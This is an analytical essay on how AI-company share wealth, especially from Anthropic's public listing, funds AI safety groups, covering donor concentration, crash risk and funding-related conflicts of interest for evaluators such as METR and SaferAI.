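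Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a public benefit fund, but its stockholders still have to approve the fund. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026) notes that Anthropic's October announcement gave no date for the approval and did not describe how the fund would be governed.

Anthropic matches its 5,300 employees' gifts of shares with its own stock, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

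| Source | Value at the listing price | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | A promise, with no recipients named |
| Public benefit fund | About $75 billion | Awaiting stockholders' approval |
| Employees' gifts | Unknown | Mostly impossible before spring 2027 |

An alignment group can't pay salaries out of any of these yet, and their value changes quickly. In June 2026 the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimated the co-founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, a third of its value at the listing. The 5% for the public benefit fund would have been worth $48.25 billion at the valuation of Anthropic's last private funding round.

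Much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. One co-founder plans to donate to a savings programme for American children, and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow. According to Fortune (2026), the organisers of a campaign for farm animals that raised $2.3 million held informal dinners with staff at AI companies, including OpenAI.

### Forty billion dollars a year

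In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He was rounding up an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Donors would give away $37 billion a year if they spent 10% of those assets annually.

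The estimate therefore depends on both companies going public at high valuations, on their shareholders keeping their promises, and on how fast they spend the money. American law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, and it sets no minimum for donor-advised funds. A 5% payout from the same $370 billion would be $18.5 billion a year.

If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than the field's main funders together expected to give in 2026. But nobody knows what share the field will get. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient Giving itself would become, because the Anthropic donors will each make their own decisions.

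He also said that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", although Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. If that happens, many of the new donors will share both an adviser and a source of wealth. Even a group with a dozen donors could then lose most of its funding if one team of grantmakers reviewed it badly or one company's shares crashed.

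### The stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved

The field's largest donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, already have ties to an AI company. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a nonvoting observer on its board. The New York Times, quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reported that the couple transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not personally profit from selling it. The stake is now worth billions of dollars. A spokesman for the couple declined to name the nonprofit.

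Bass (2026), a critic who posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, claimed that Good Ventures holds the shares and that they make up most of its portfolio. He said they were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.

Bass's figures imply that the stake grew about 15-fold. That is plausible, because Anthropic's valuation rose almost 16-fold, from $61.5 billion in a March 2025 funding round to $965 billion in its last private round. If Bass is right about the starting value and the nonprofit has sold nothing, its shares were worth up to $12 billion at the listing.

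It is harder to check whether Good Ventures received the stake. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which summarises the foundation's tax returns, shows $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024, before the transfer, but doesn't list individual investments. If Good Ventures received the stake and its other assets have stayed the same, Anthropic shares made up about 49% of its portfolio on Bass's valuation and would have made up 60% at the listing. If another nonprofit received them, the figure could be zero. Private foundations have to disclose their large donors, so Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2025 should show whether it received the shares.

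The older returns do show that, in the two years to June 2024, the foundation received $2.7 billion in contributions and paid out $715 million. Its grants therefore depended partly on how much of their remaining fortune the couple chose to add.

Coefficient Giving's staff expected Good Ventures to provide roughly $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, 2.6 times what the foundation paid out for all causes in the year to June 2024. Gains on Anthropic shares could help explain how the couple can afford this. But they could also afford it by using up their other wealth faster, and Tuna told Stanford PACS that they were approaching a rate of giving that would do so.

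Other large funders also have financial ties to AI companies. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic in 2021, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Tallinn's fund accounted for 71% of the money that AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Each relies on at least one donor who has held a stake in a leading AI company.

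### From the share price to a renewal

A fall in share prices affects a new alignment group in stages. Suppose a hypothetical foundation has $12 billion in one AI company's shares and $8 billion in other investments. It pays out 10% of its assets each year and has already promised $600 million of next year's money under multi-year grants. Then the AI company's shares fall by 80%, and a wider market decline reduces the foundation's other investments by 25%.

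| Billions of dollars | Before the fall | After the fall | After, if it had sold half its AI shares first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's shares | 12.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Other investments | 8.0 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Total assets | 20.0 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Yearly payout at 10% | 2.00 | 0.84 | 1.17 |
| Already promised | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Left for renewals and new grants | 1.40 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

The foundation's assets fall by 58%, but the money left for renewals and new grants falls by 83%, because the foundation first has to pay what it has already promised to other groups. If the groups due for renewal need $800 million, the foundation can pay only 30% of that, even if it makes no grants to new groups.

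Suppose one of them is the group that spends $1.5 million a year. It gets $1.2 million from the foundation and $300,000 from employees of the AI company, whose gifts also fall by 80%, to $60,000. If the foundation doesn't renew its grant, a reserve of one year's spending lasts about 12 and a half months, only about two weeks longer than it would without the employees' gifts. If the $300,000 came instead from donors who had no AI shares and kept giving, the reserve would last 15 months.

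The foundation can reduce the effect of the fall by selling shares beforehand, as the last column shows, or by paying out more than 10% afterward. To keep spending $2 billion a year, it would have to pay out 24% of its remaining assets, which would use them up in a little over four years unless they recovered. Open Philanthropy was more cautious when its assets halved in 2022. It paused many new commitments and then raised its standard for making grants.

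Grantees can protect themselves against gaps in funding by saving. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood Research reported income of about $10 million for 2023 and $22,060 for 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets, or about 27 months of spending at that rate. There was no crash that year, and the low figure may only reflect when its grants arrived, but a group without savings would still have closed.

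### How likely is a crash, and would the money still matter?

At a meeting on AI safety strategy in October 2026, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen asked how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). He suspected that Tallinn, Moskovitz, the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation were all heavily exposed to AI.

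Claude put the chance at 10%. One commenter on the questions, though optimistic about the companies, thought it was "not that low" and would have guessed higher. Neither estimate comes with published reasoning. Still, 10% over two years is about 5% a year, the same as the chance of a shock to all funders in the earlier example with four equal donors, so that assumption wasn't especially pessimistic.

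Another reply was that a crash might not matter much, "because funding is worth much less in that world". If AI companies lose most of their value because their systems have stopped improving, dangerous AI is probably further away, and funding alignment research is less urgent. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and the donors have more to give when the field needs it most. AI shares are therefore sensible to hold for a donor who wants to spend in proportion to the danger.

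But the shares can crash while AI keeps improving. Competition could push prices down until no AI company makes much profit, or a government could shut one company and favour another, as Chen himself suggested. The donors would then lose their money while the danger from AI remained. If half of crashes are of this kind, a 10% chance of a crash includes a 5% chance that alignment groups lose their funding while they still need it.

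The reply also leaves out the time it takes to rebuild a research group. Slower AI progress would give alignment research a good opportunity to catch up, but not if the researchers have had to take other jobs. Money kept in less volatile investments would be especially useful then, because salaries and computer prices might also be lower.

Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, calls AI shares potentially the largest concentration of wealth sympathetic to effective altruism since FTX collapsed. As with FTX, there is a risk because much of the money depends on a few young companies. But Anthropic's shareholders can sell on a public market once their restrictions end, and a nonprofit that already holds shares can sell them and keep the proceeds for later grants. FTX's grantees had no such protection. Whether alignment groups get this protection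 now depends on how soon the donors sell, and few donors have published a plan to sell.

### Do evaluators gain when Anthropic does?

A group could have secure funding and still face a conflict of interest. Stan wrote in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of leading AI systems was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If the groups that test Anthropic's models receive money that grows with its share price, they have a financial reason not to damage the company.

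That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. His example was METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and he compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Bass replied that METR was effectively on Anthropic's payroll, because the organisations that fund it depend on Anthropic shares.

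He also accused the same funders of paying for exaggerated warnings about AI, which he thought served Anthropic by creating demand for regulation. On his account, a mild report on Anthropic protects the value of its shares and an alarming one builds support for regulation. His version of the charge is nearly impossible to test, because no finding could count in METR's favour.

Gyges (2026) makes a more careful case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, although the answer is still a flat no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, advised METR. He is married to Anthropic's president and now works at Anthropic. METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. It had only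 about 35 employees to check a company with thousands. Anthropic could also end the arrangement whenever it liked, whereas a bank can't end its regulator's oversight.

Years before this argument, METR disclosed Karnofsky's marriage on a page that listed him as an unpaid adviser (METR's *Holden Karnofsky*). Disclosure lets readers give a report less weight, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

Gyges points to $10 million that METR received from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

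The size of this incentive can be estimated. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If that included the RAND money, the RAND money made up 14% of the total. Suppose that Coefficient Giving's money came from the invented foundation above, with 60% of its assets in Anthropic, and that a damning report by METR lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%. The foundation's payout would fall by 3%. If METR's part of that payout also fell by 3%, METR would lose about $300,000, or 0.4% of its funding.

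That is a weak reason to soften a report, especially for a group whose donors fund it for its reputation for honesty. Even a group that got all its money from the foundation would lose only 3%. Both groups would lose far more if Anthropic failed, so they have a stronger incentive to keep the company from failing than to flatter it in any one report.

A donor could also punish a critical group directly, without waiting for the share price to move. The known donors have shown little sign of wanting to. Moskovitz told the New York Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing", and called on Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. The couple gave up their own profit from the shares by moving them to a nonprofit. But the nonprofit still has more to give when the shares rise, so the conflict remains for groups that receive its grants.

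SaferAI, another evaluator, scores companies on their safety practices. It gets most of its money from Tallinn and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. It has downgraded Anthropic three times, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, but still consistently ranks it first. This is mixed evidence of bias, since either an honest evaluator or a slightly biased one could have given those scores.

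Gyges's argument about access seems stronger to me than the one about funding. An evaluator that loses access to a company's unreleased models can't evaluate them, however much money it has. Anthropic has answered part of this objection in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. According to Syzov's Ukrainian report on the arrangement (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops and office space, and Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customers' data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms don't prevent Anthropic from ending METR's access later.

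Anthropic itself falls short of its standard elsewhere. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said that pooled or government funding would be better. Pooling would stop a company from choosing how much each evaluator gets, but the money would still shrink if AI companies did badly. Only funding from governments or from donors with other sources of wealth could avoid both problems.

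### How METR gets its money

METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Most of that was probably the $1.25 million grant that replaced the centre's money from FTX. METR then moved away from Open Philanthropy, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes the move as deliberate.

METR received its first very large sum through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run by the organisers of the TED talks. Its current list of supporters also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Coefficient Giving. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

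METR's funding is much more varied than that of most groups its age, but it isn't entirely separate from AI wealth. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Tallinn, invested early in Anthropic.

METR has never accepted payment from AI companies, but it uses the free model access they provide for both its research and its evaluations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in a fundraising post that it used to be open to gifts from individual employees of these companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now can't accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, which presumably covers gifts through donor-advised funds. Barnes also sold all the OpenAI shares she still had from an earlier job there, to avoid a real or apparent conflict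 of interest (Barnes).

### What independence cost METR

METR's stricter rule will cost it more from spring 2027, when many Anthropic employees can first give away most of their shares. Other groups will be able to ask them for money, and Anthropic will match the gifts, but METR can't accept the gifts or the matching money. The rule also seems to exclude the co-founders' $112 billion for as long as they work at the company.

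METR has had to raise money elsewhere while competing for staff with companies that pay far more. Barnes wrote that this limited its hiring. METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

METR's success with outside funders also gave some of its usual funders a reason to give elsewhere. Under Barnes's post, a commenter congratulated METR on the Audacious Project money, then tentatively advised individual donors in effective altruism to support other groups, because METR had shown it could raise money from people who would otherwise have spent it less well. This is good advice for the field as a whole, but METR could lose small donors if they follow it.

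METR eventually raised the money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which looks like the first year of its $68 million grant. METR's $71 million in commitments is about the same as that whole grant, though METR had to persuade many donors rather than just one, as Epoch did. So METR probably lost mainly time, along with whatever research it could have done if it had been able to hire sooner.

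A new evaluator would find the same policy much harder to follow. METR already had several years of published work and a reputation among governments when it raised the $71 million. A group with three employees and no results would have to turn down Coefficient Giving, the most likely source of its first grant, and AI company employees, who are among the few individual donors able to judge its work.
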